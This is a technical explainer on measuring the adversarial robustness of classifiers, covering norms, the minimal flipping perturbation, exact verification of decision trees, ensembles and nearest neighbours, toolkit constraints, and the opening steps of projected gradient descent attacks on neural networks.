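# Robustness metrics and model classes: why many measures fit only some machine learning models, and how to choose one

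## What a robustness metric measures and what it needs from the model

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, and returns one label from a fixed list. Robustness is how well its output holds up when something changes, for example when a camera gets dirty, an attacker alters a few pixels, or the classifier is used at a new hospital with different patients. A robustness metric expresses this as a number. Many of these metrics work on only some kinds of model, because the calculation requires something that other kinds lack.

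Part of the difficulty is that "robustness" is ill-defined, as *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) found in its summary of 380 papers. The general definition it reports concerns errors in a model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, but the two main branches of research it identifies both concern changes to the inputs.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define a deployed model as robust if its predictive performance does not fall below a permitted tolerance when its input data varies within a specified domain of changes. They would set a tighter tolerance for a clinical decision aid than for a spam filter. A complete robustness claim therefore specifies the output that must stay stable (such as one prediction or accuracy over a whole test set), the change it must withstand, and how the size of that change is measured.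 Two metrics that differ on these points can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### The kinds of model

A model class is a family of models with the same mathematical form. For robustness, the useful property of each class is the shape of its decision boundary, the set of inputs where the model switches from one label to another.

A linear model multiplies each feature (each number in the input) by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the total. Its boundary is flat, a line for two features and a plane for three. A kernel support vector machine compares the input with stored training examples using a similarity function, the kernel, and adds up the weighted similarities, so its boundary can curve. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the whole training set and gives a new input the most common label among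 the few stored examples closest to it.

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether blood pressure exceeds 140, until it reaches a label. These tests divide the input space into boxes. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, adds up or averages the outputs of many trees, which divides the space into many more, smaller boxes. A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each, and its decision boundaries can bend almost anywhere.

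A generative probabilistic classifier learns a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of class and features. It then predicts the class that has the highest joint probability with the observed features. The simplest case is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) contrasts these models with discriminative classifiers, which estimate the probability of each class given the features without modeling the features themselves.

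This description fits language models (neural networks that read and write text) least well, because a word can't be changed by 0.01 and the output is rarely one label from a short list.

### The smallest change that flips a prediction

Many robustness metrics are meant to measure the minimal adversarial perturbation, r*. For an input x, r* is the size of the smallest change δ that makes the model give x + δ a different label from x. A large r* means that x is far from the decision boundary.

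Which change is smallest depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Suppose a change raises one feature by 6 and lowers another by 8. The L0 norm is the number of changed features, which is 2. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 14. L2 is the straight-line distance, 10, and L∞ is the largest single change, 8. All but L0 rely on a unit of one feature being comparable to a unit of another, which is reasonable for pixels but doubtful for a table of ages and incomes, unless someone rescales the columns first.

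For a linear model, r* takes one line of arithmetic. Let the weights be w = (3, 4) and the constant b = −5, and let the model predict "yes" when the score is positive. The input x = (2, 1) has a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5, so a change must lower the score by at least 5 to flip the label. Reducing the first feature by one unit lowers the score by 3, and reducing the second by one unit lowers it by 4. The smallest change that flips the label depends on which norm measures its size.

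| Norm | Calculation | r* | Cheapest change | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 / √(3² + 4²) | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| L∞ | 5 / (3 + 4) | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−5/7, −5/7) | (9/7, 2/7) |
| L1 | 5 / max(3, 4) | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −5/4) | (2, −1/4) |

Under L∞, moving the second feature as far as the first doesn't increase the distance, so the best change moves both. L1 adds up the changes to all features, so the best change moves only the feature with the largest weight. The L2 distance lies between these two, and its best change is perpendicular to the boundary. Under L0, r* is 1, because a large enough change to either feature alone reaches the boundary. Each of these changes ends at a score of exactly zero, and moving any further in the same direction flips the label.

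The same model thus has three different robustness values at the same input, and a reported value means little without its norm. The value also depends on the range of allowed inputs. If the features cannot go below zero, the L1 solution in the table is not allowed. The second feature can then fall only from 1 to 0, so the first must fall by 1/3 to make up the rest, and r* in L1 rises to 4/3.

This closed form, score divided by steepness, exists because a linear model has a flat boundary and its score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the slope at x holds all the way to the boundary. A model with the score x₁² + x₂² − 1 instead has a circular boundary of radius 1. At (2, 0) its score is 3 and its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, has length 4. The linear formula gives a distance of 0.75, but the true distance is 1. At (0.5, 0) the formula again gives 0.75,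 but the true distance is 0.5, so the formula can be too low or too high. At the centre the formula is undefined because the gradient is zero, although the boundary is still only 1 away. The formula fails everywhere on a decision tree, because the tree's output is constant inside each box and its gradient there is zero.

### Exact values, bounds and estimates

For most models, then, r* can't be calculated directly from a formula. A metric may still compute it exactly by searching the model's structure. Where that takes too much computation, the metric may instead give lower and upper bounds on r* or an estimate of it.

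Any change that flips the label gives an upper bound on r*. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe an attack that searches for such a change in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the paper that accompanies an open-source library for attacking and defending models. The attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method, changes every feature by the same amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss (its training penalty), and increases that amount in small steps until the label flips or the change reaches a limit. On the linear example with steps of 0.1, each step takes 0.7 off the score. Seven steps leave the score at 0.1 and the eighth flips the label, so the attack gives an upper bound of 0.8 in L∞, while the true r* is about 0.71. A weaker attack would give a larger bound, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

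A lower bound, or certificate, comes from a proof that no change below some size can alter the model's prediction. One such proof uses a Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a function can change over a stated region. Suppose an analyst can prove only that the example's score never changes by more than 10 per unit of L∞ distance. Lowering the score by 5 then takes a change of at least 0.5, so r* is at least 0.5. The exact rate is 7, so a tighter proof could raise the bound to about 0.71.

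An estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on r*. If the analyst samples points near x and uses the steepest slope in the sample, there may be a steeper slope between the samples, and the resulting estimate may then be larger than r*. The CLEVER score uses sampled gradients in this way. Nicolae and colleagues describe it as an estimate of a lower bound, which is weaker than a proved lower bound.

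Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change within a fixed size ε. An exact method counts the inputs that the model gets right and whose r* exceeds ε. If ε is 0.75, the input in the example is vulnerable because its r* is 0.71, but the attack with steps of 0.1 finds nothing below 0.8, so an evaluator relying on it would count the input as safe. If ε is 0.6, the input is safe, but a certificate of 0.5 cannot confirm it. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the value measured with certificates and the value measured with attacks, and may equal either.

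A related metric ignores whether the output is correct. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which no other input within distance ε produces a different output. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore scores well. The definition assumes deterministic decoding, so that a prompt always produces the same output. The metric is at most one minus the probability that two randomly drawn inputs lie within ε of each other and produce different outputs. Estimating this upper bound requires only outputs from the model, but the bound is often loose. If random pairs almost never lie that close together, it stays near one however fragile the model is.

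### What a metric needs from the model

Each of these calculations uses some information about the model, and the amount varies a great deal.

Predicted labels are the least a metric can require from a classifier. Anyone who can run the classifier can see them, so accuracy on altered data and label-only attacks (searches that use only predicted labels) work with every model class.

A model's scores are numbers, one for each class, and are often probabilities. Unlike a label alone, they show how close the other classes came to being chosen. Most model classes can produce some kind of score, though a nearest-neighbour vote among five examples can give each class only six possible values.

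Gradients require a score that changes smoothly with the input. Linear models, neural networks and support vector machines with smooth kernels have such a score. The outputs of trees and nearest-neighbour votes change in jumps, and their gradient is zero between jumps.

Access to a model's weights or tree structure makes proofs possible. The formula for linear models needs the weights w, and an exact method for trees needs every threshold. Companies usually disclose less than this about models they rent out over the internet.

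A joint distribution over inputs and classes is the rarest requirement for a model to meet, since only generative classifiers have one. A model that meets a more demanding requirement does not always meet the less demanding ones. A random forest has no useful gradient even when its whole structure is available, and a naive Bayes model has a joint distribution even if its features are categories, for which gradients make no sense.

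The joint distribution also makes it possible to perturb the model's probabilities instead of the input, as Detavernier and De Bock do. They reason that the learned distribution will differ from the real one because training data are limited and conditions shift after deployment. They define the robustness of a prediction as the smallest perturbation of the distribution that can change the prediction. One such perturbation, epsilon-contamination, replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with an arbitrary other one. Suppose the model gives the observed features a joint probability of 0.06 with the predicted class and 0.03 with the runner-up. The worst contamination puts its whole share on the runner-up with exactly those features, and the prediction flips at an ε of about 0.029. This figure can't be compared with an r* of 0.71, because it is a share of probability and not a distance.

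This method typically gives a robustness of zero when the features are continuous, because contamination can add unlimited probability density at the single observed point. Researchers have avoided this problem by perturbing the internal parameters of particular models, but the resulting methods work only for those models.

### The same restrictions in software

In working code, these limits can cause type errors. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that Nicolae and colleagues describe, supports all popular machine learning frameworks and all data types, according to its documentation, but its metrics are more restrictive. In its *art.metrics* module, the function that verifies robustness for trees accepts only classifiers of type ClassifierDecisionTree. CLEVER accepts only classifiers that supply both class gradients and loss gradients.

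In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whether a model qualifies depends on its wrapper, the code that presents an outside model to the library. The module *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* covers scikit-learn, a Python library of standard models, and its wrappers supply the following.

| scikit-learn model | Class gradients (for CLEVER) | List of trees (for the tree verifier) |
|---|---|---|
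| Logistic regression, support vector machine | yes | no |
| Random forest, extra trees, gradient boosting | no | yes |
| Single decision tree, AdaBoost, bagging | no | no |
| Nearest neighbours | no dedicated wrapper | no dedicated wrapper |

No row has a "yes" in both columns. Neither CLEVER nor the tree verifier runs on both a logistic regression and a random forest, so neither can be used to compare them. The third row reflects a gap in the software more than in the mathematics, since a single decision tree is easier to analyse than a forest. The decision tree's wrapper exposes the threshold at each node but lists no method that returns trees in the form the verifier uses.

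The empirical robustness function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts any classifier, but the attack it uses can still restrict which models it works with. The library can wrap almost anything as a classifier, because its class for black-box models needs only a function that returns predicted labels, or even a table of inputs and their labels. But the user must also choose an attack from a fixed list, and each attack has its own requirements. The fast gradient sign method, for example, needs a loss gradient, which the black-box wrapper does not list.

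The documentation describes the score as equivalent to the minimal perturbation an attacker needs, but the formula in the paper differs from r* in three ways. It uses the size of the change the attack found, which is an upper bound on r*. It divides that size by the size of the input, so the linear example, with an attack result of 0.8 and an input whose L∞ norm is 2, would score 0.4. And it averages over successful attacks only. If an attack fails on 99 inputs out of 100, the score reflects only the remaining input, so a model on which almost every attack fails can score as less robust than one on which every attack succeeds with somewhat larger changes.

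### One measure for each class, or one for all

Researchers are still building metrics for particular model classes. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) develops methods for the two kinds of generative classifier in its title. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) covers only classifiers with a softmax output, the usual final step that turns a neural network's scores into probabilities, and notes that other tasks would require a reformulated metric. Even a metric called "model-agnostic" may cover only one family of models. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term for a metric that applies to any graph neural network, a network that takes graphs as input.

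*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) removes the need for a generative model. It also perturbs a joint distribution, but it measures the perturbation by how far it shifts the odds between events. The probability of the features then cancels out, and the robustness of a prediction is the gap between the two highest class probabilities divided by the highest. A less confident prediction can therefore be more robust. Top probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a robustness of 0.5, while 0.2 and 0.02, in a problem with dozens of classes, give 0.9.

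They compared this score with a metric designed for generative forests, using both to decide which predictions to discard as unreliable. The general score did better in the two datasets they plot, clearly so in one, and they report similar behaviour on the others. This supports using a general score, though the experiment tested whether low scores flag wrong predictions, not whether high scores indicate resistance to an attacker. Because the general score is computed from the model's probabilities, an overconfident model gets a robustness score that is too high. Lassance and De Bock advise calibrating the model first, so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

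A metric that uses all the information available from one model class can return an exact r* or a proof, but it may have no equivalent for other classes. Metrics that need only labels or scores work on nearly all models, but they may miss weaknesses that a closer examination of the model would find. Researchers disagree about whether to accept the first limitation and fit the metric to each model class, or accept the second and use one metric for all of them.

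## The case for exact measures built on a model's structure: trees and nearest neighbours

The definition of r* is the same for every classifier, and only the method of calculating it depends on the model. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers divide the input space into regions with straight edges and give one label throughout each region. Anyone who can list the regions can calculate the distance from an input to the nearest region with a different label. That distance is r* itself, so no attack could find a smaller one.

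A measure that ignores a tree's regions has much less information to use, because the tree's gradient is zero inside every region and does not show where the boundary lies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that, for the same reason, proof methods designed for neural networks do not carry over directly to trees.

### One tree

Chen and colleagues compute r* exactly for a single tree, in time proportional to the number of nodes. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree with a box containing every possible input, and each test splits the current box in two. If the test is whether x₁ exceeds 0.5, one branch keeps the part with x₁ up to 0.5 and the other keeps the rest. Every leaf ends up with its own box, which is an interval for each feature.

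The distance from x to a box is computed one feature at a time. A feature inside the box's interval needs no change, and any other feature must move to the nearer end of the interval. The norm of these changes is the distance to the box, and r* is the smallest such distance among the leaves whose label differs from x's.

A decision tree might first test whether x₁ exceeds 0.5. If it does, the tree predicts "yes" when x₂ exceeds 0.2. Otherwise, it predicts "yes" only when x₂ exceeds 0.7. The input (0.4, 0.1) gets a "no", and moving it into either of two other leaves would change the prediction to "yes".

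| Box of the "yes" leaf | Change needed | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ up to 0.5, x₂ above 0.7 | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| x₁ above 0.5, x₂ above 0.2 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 2 |

So r* is 0.1 in L∞, 0.14 in L2 and 0.2 in L1, but the L0 value of 1 comes from the other leaf, which requires a large change to a single feature. As with the linear model, the input must move very slightly past these values. Chen and colleagues worked only with L∞, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the linear-time method also works for the other norms.

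Chen and colleagues also use the boxes to test features one at a time. They let one feature take any value, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the input can reach a leaf with a different label. If it cannot, that feature alone cannot change the prediction. They used this check to map the pixels of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. An attack could not produce such a map, because failing to find a harmful value for a pixel does not prove that there is none.

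### Why many trees are harder

An input change that affects one tree in an ensemble may not affect the others. For example, an ensemble might have three one-split trees that each vote +1 or −1, and the sign of the total gives the label. Tree A votes +1 if x₁ exceeds 0.5, tree B if x₁ exceeds 0.8, and tree C if x₂ exceeds 0.6.

At x = (0.4, 0.1) all three trees vote −1, so two of them must switch to make the total positive. A switches when x₁ changes by 0.1, B when x₁ changes by 0.4, and C when x₂ changes by 0.5. Raising x₁ by 0.4 switches both A and B, while switching any pair that includes C takes a change of at least 0.5. The ensemble's r* in L∞ is therefore 0.4, although tree A switches after a change of only 0.1.

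In this example, it would have been enough to calculate each tree's distance separately and take the second smallest. That does not work in general, because the changes that fool two trees may conflict. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is 11 and an attacker can move it by up to 2. One tree errs if x₁ falls to 10 and another if it rises above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both at once, so the majority of three trees is always right. Checking the trees one at a time would wrongly suggest that the ensemble is vulnerable.

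Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not-b or c".

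The translation represents each variable by a feature, which counts as true if it exceeds 0.5, and each clause by a tree. The clause is false on only one path through its tree, and the leaf at the end of that path scores minus the number of clauses. Every other leaf scores 1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13, and an input that fails even one scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding any input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. This is hard even with no limit on the input's distance, so changing the norm does not remove the difficulty.

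Exact verification is easier for ensembles of one-split trees, like the example above, but only under some norms. Wang and colleagues showed that it takes polynomial time for L∞ and L0, and is NP-complete for L1, L2 and the other norms between L0 and L∞. Under L∞, each feature can move by the full ε independently of the others, so a verifier can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results. If ε is slightly above 0.4, changing x₁ can turn both A and B to +1, but x₂ cannot reach C's threshold, so the total is +1. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, used this separation to calculate the exact robust error of such ensembles over a whole test set.

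Under L2, a single limit applies to the combined change across all features, so the attacker must decide which thresholds are worth crossing. Wang and colleagues proved that this choice is as hard as the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

### Exact answers for ensembles

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and actual models may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for r* as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For the three trees above, the program has the following parts.

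- **Threshold variables.** Each threshold has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input is at or below it and 0 otherwise. Call them p_A (for x₁ and 0.5), p_B (for x₁ and 0.8) and p_C (for x₂ and 0.6). Any value up to 0.5 is also below 0.8, so the program requires p_A ≤ p_B.
- **Leaf variables.** Each leaf has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input reaches it. The two leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1, and the variable for the "low" leaf must equal the tree's threshold variable. In deeper trees, two inequalities at each internal node link its threshold variable to the leaves below it.
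- **The wrong label.** Multiplying each leaf variable by its leaf's vote and adding up the results gives the ensemble's score, which must be at least zero.
- **The distance.** A variable b must be at least as large as the change to each feature. The change to x₁ is 0.4 − 0.1p_A − 0.3p_B, which comes to 0 if both variables are 1, 0.1 if only p_B is 1, and 0.4 if both are 0. The change to x₂ is 0.5 − 0.5p_C.

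The solver minimises b and finds 0.4, with p_A and p_B equal to 0 and p_C equal to 1, the same solution as before. For L0, L1 and L2, the program minimises a weighted sum of the threshold variables and does not need b.

This formulation can also include rules about which inputs are possible. For example, if a record has one yes-or-no feature for each job category, a constraint can require exactly one of them to be "yes". r* then excludes changes that would give a person two job categories or none.

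Chen and colleagues use a graph instead. For a given ε, they draw a node for each leaf whose box comes within ε of x, and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all of the boxes share a common point, which is not true of circles, for example. So if a clique has one leaf from every tree, some input within ε of x reaches all of those leaves. The model's prediction can change if the total score of any such clique has the opposite sign to the score at x.

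At an ε of 0.45, the example has three such cliques. The total is −3 with all trees in their low leaves, −1 with only A in its high leaf, and +1 with A and B in their high leaves, so the label can flip. At an ε of 0.35, the input cannot reach B's high leaf and the highest total is −1, so the label cannot flip. Repeating the test for different values of ε narrows down r*.

With K trees of n leaves each and d features, this takes time at most on the order of nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. That is manageable for a few trees or a few features, but not for hundreds of both.

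For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound on r* instead of its exact value. They combine the trees in small groups, find the cliques exactly within each group, and then assume that the worst results of all the groups can occur together. This can only overestimate what an attacker can do, so the bound is a valid certificate. Merging groups tightens the bound until it equals r*, and the user can stop at any point. In the example where x₁ is 11, putting the two conflicting trees in one group removes the false alarm.

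They tested this on gradient-boosted trees, with all features scaled from 0 to 1, and compared it with the mixed-integer program and a label-only attack. The table shows average L∞ distances over 500 inputs for conventionally trained models on four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Label-only attack (upper bound) | Exact r* | Grouped cliques (lower bound) | Time per input, exact | Time per input, lower bound |
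|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

These results are the best evidence for using a model's structure. The attack's distance was about 5% too large on the breast cancer data, but about 35 times too large on Webspam, a spam-detection dataset. An evaluator with only the attack would not know which case applied. The lower bound stayed within about a third of the exact value on all four datasets.

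The largest difference in speed was on HIGGS, a physics dataset, where the exact program took 68 minutes per input and the lower bound took 1.3 seconds. On a 200-tree MNIST model trained to resist attacks, the grouped method proved that 78% of test images keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.2 in L∞. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact program. The true robust accuracy may be higher, since the 78% counts only images the method could certify.

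### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier's regions also have straight edges, although it has no thresholds. With one neighbour, the region of a training point, called its Voronoi cell, contains every input closer to that point than to any other training point. The edge between two neighbouring cells runs halfway between their training points. A cell is therefore defined by linear inequalities, at most one for each other training point, and standard solvers can quickly find its closest point to x. The smallest distance from x to a cell with a different label is r*.

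Suppose the training data has a "no" point at (0, 0) and a "yes" point at (4, 0). The edge between them is the line where the first feature equals 2. For the input (1, 2), the nearest point on that line is (2, 2), so r* in L2 is 1. An attack that heads directly for the "yes" point crosses the line at (2, 1.33), a distance of 1.20 from the input, so it overestimates r* by a fifth.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method for any classifier that divides its input space into convex regions, each with a single label. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Nearest neighbours, single trees and tree ensembles all qualify, so the same procedure gives an r* that means the same thing for each of them.

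The difficulty is the number of regions. A classifier that uses k neighbours can have a region for every set of k training points, or about 166 million regions for three neighbours and 1,000 points. An ensemble can have a region for every combination of leaves, although many are impossible. The three trees above have eight combinations, but only six can occur, because x₁ cannot be both below 0.5 and above 0.8. Yang and colleagues found that most combinations were impossible in random forests trained on real data.

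They therefore ran the exact method only for one neighbour and single trees. For other models, they searched only the regions around the closest training points with a different label, 50 of them for three neighbours and 100 for random forests, which gives an upper bound.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on nine datasets, measuring L∞ distances for 100 correctly classified inputs per dataset. For one neighbour, the average distance from the limited search was never more than 0.003 above the exact average, while a label-only attack gave distances between 1.4 and 4.8 times the exact ones. For random forests, where the exact method was too slow to run, the limited search beat the label-only attack on only five of the nine datasets, so its good results for nearest neighbours do not carry over to forests. They compressed the image datasets to 25 features before training, so those distances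 do not correspond directly to changes in pixels.

An exact r* is also useful for judging a defence, since a rise in the distance an attack finds may only mean that the attack has become less effective. Yang and colleagues proposed removing the fewest training points needed to leave any two with different labels at least 0.6 apart. For one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, this raised the average r* by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7, depending on the dataset. Adding attacked examples to the training set, a common defence for neural networks, reduced r* on eight of the nine datasets. These averages cover only inputs that the model classifies correctly, so they don't reflect any accuracy lost by discarding training data.

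### The cost of an exact answer

The main objection to exact measures is how long they take to compute. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees on digit images, including millions of altered ones to make the model harder to attack. Their solver was still searching for an exact answer after a day, so for this model they reported the smallest change found within an hour, which is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

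An upper bound is still enough to answer some questions. The altered training images had a limited number of changed pixels, which is an L0 constraint. In L1, L2 and L∞, the upper bounds for the new model were well below the exact values for the original one. Since the new model's true distances cannot exceed these bounds, the training made it easier to attack in those norms. The improvement in L0 is less certain, because a longer search might have found smaller changes.

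More recent timings show the same problem. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran Kantchelian's program with an open-source solver on random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Solving time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and number of trees. However, the ε at which attacks would succeed on 10% of correctly classified inputs barely changed once the forest had enough trees, and searching for it with a tenth of the trees was between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. A smaller forest of the same depth can therefore estimate typical robustness well, but it cannot certify any prediction of the full forest. Gerlach and colleagues still consider exact verification generally possible for trees, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks.

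Calzavara and colleagues avoid slow exact checks by changing the model. In their approach, verifiable learning, developers train only models from a class with a fast exact check. For trees, that class is large-spread ensembles. If an attacker can change a feature by at most k, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. A feature can then cross a threshold in only one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict.

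The check finds the smallest change that makes each tree misclassify the input, sorts these changes by size, and combines just enough of the smallest ones to make a majority of trees wrong. The combined size is the largest individual size under L∞ and the sum of the sizes under L0. The prediction is safe if the combined size exceeds k. The running time is nearly proportional to the total number of nodes.

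The thresholds on x₁ in the three-tree example are 0.3 apart, so the ensemble counts as large-spread if k is below 0.15. At a k of 0.14 only tree A can switch, and the check is enough to confirm that the prediction is safe. It can't be used to show that r* is 0.4, because the ensemble is no longer large-spread at that distance. A large spread therefore makes it easy to compute robust accuracy at a chosen k, but not to find r*.

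Ordinary random forests do not meet the condition. In Calzavara's experiments, any two trees violated it, because trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on important features. The training method therefore adds trees one at a time and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. The table compares the results with ordinary random forests, using 101 trees of depth up to 6 and the largest L∞ change tested. The figure is a range where the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

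| Dataset (largest change) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 (0.015) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes (0.015) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA, malware (0.015) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam (0.0006) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

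Checking the MNIST test set took 129 seconds for the large-spread model, with no failures. An existing verifier took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and failed on 190 images. The large-spread model was no less accurate than the ordinary forest on MNIST, but on Webspam its accuracy was nine points lower and its robust accuracy one point higher.

On the malware data, Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread model relied more on categorical features, which small numerical changes can't push across a threshold. That protects the model from an attacker who can shift a feature by 0.015, but not from one who can replace one category with another. Gerlach and colleagues ran into a related problem when they converted categories to numbers, because the conversion places some categories further apart than others for no good reason.

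Boosted trees make verification harder still, because each tree contributes a score instead of a single vote. An attacker may have to choose between a small change to the input that barely alters the score and a larger one that alters it a lot. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) proved in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that exact verification of large-spread boosted ensembles takes polynomial time under L∞ but remains NP-hard under other norms. They also provide an algorithm for those norms that is fast in practice.

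Verifiable learning applies during training, so it can't help a hospital that needs to know how robust its existing random forest is. The hospital must either do the computation needed for an exact answer or accept a bound.

### Figures that depend on the test sample

Even an exact calculation of robust accuracy also describes only the inputs in the test set. To test how much this matters, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, created 100 plausible alternatives to each test set by moving every input slightly at random, and recomputed the exact robust accuracy each time. For a seven-tree model on breast cancer data, with moves of up to 0.07, accuracy ranged from 0.941 to 0.956 and robust accuracy from 0.904 to 0.956.

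Their alternative measure is resilience. A model is resilient on an input if it classifies that input correctly whatever the attacker does, and the attacker cannot change the prediction for any other input in a small neighbourhood around it. Resilience is the share of test inputs that meet both conditions, so it can never exceed robust accuracy.

r* is enough to determine resilience in the simplest case, where the attacker can change every feature by up to δ and the neighbourhood extends up to η in each feature. A correctly classified input is then resilient when its r* in L∞ exceeds δ + η. In the three-tree example r* is 0.4, so with a δ of 0.3 the input is resilient for an η of 0.05 but not for 0.15. With an η of 0.15, the neighbourhood includes an input with an x₁ of 0.55, which the attacker can raise to 0.85, past both thresholds. Reporting the distribution of r* over the test set, instead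 of robust accuracy at a single ε, would let readers apply this test with their own δ and η.

Calzavara and colleagues mostly studied attackers who can change only one feature, for whom this shortcut does not work. Their method examines the model without test data and marks every region where such an attacker might change the prediction. An input counts as resilient only if its neighbourhood avoids those regions. The marked regions may be larger than necessary, so the method gives a lower bound on resilience.

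Resilience can rank two models in the opposite order from robust accuracy. On the breast cancer data, robust training gave a single tree of depth 5 a higher robust accuracy than ordinary training (0.941 against 0.911) but a lower resilience for a neighbourhood of 0.05 (0.793 against 0.874). The researchers also built a test set from the worst neighbours they had sampled, which gives an upper bound on resilience. This bound matched the lower bound for both trees, so the robustly trained tree does have more inputs close to points where it fails.

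Computing resilience is slow for ensembles. The analysis took less than a second for a single tree and about 16 minutes for 17 trees, using 20 processor threads, and 17 trees is far fewer than the 200 in the models that Chen and colleagues certified. The user can stop the analysis early and still get a valid lower bound, and once it finishes, the result applies to any test set.

Global robustness is the stricter requirement that no permitted change alters the prediction for any possible input. If an attacker can change every feature, only a model that always gives the same answer can meet this requirement, since any other model has inputs right next to its decision boundary. It is more reasonable when only certain features may change. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) treats global robustness as a form of fairness, which matters for trees because organisations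 often use them on records about individual people. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) also takes a quantitative approach, measuring how sensitive an ensemble is, whereas a yes-or-no test would fail nearly every model.

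## Neural networks: gradient attacks and certificates

A neural network made of ReLU units also divides the input space into regions. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the whole network is a linear model within each region. In principle an evaluator could check the regions one by one, as with a tree, but large networks have far too many. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Evaluators therefore use attacks to find upper bounds on r* and proofs to find lower bounds.

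Networks also have something that trees lack, a useful gradient, and researchers built most of the well-known robustness metrics around it.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack on a neural network is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a largest allowed change ε and, under L∞, follows the steps that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

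1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region, by resetting any feature that has moved more than ε to the limit.
5. Go back to step 2, often a hundred times or more, and then check the label.

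If the label has changed, x is not robust at ε. If it has not, the attacker has learned only that this search failed.

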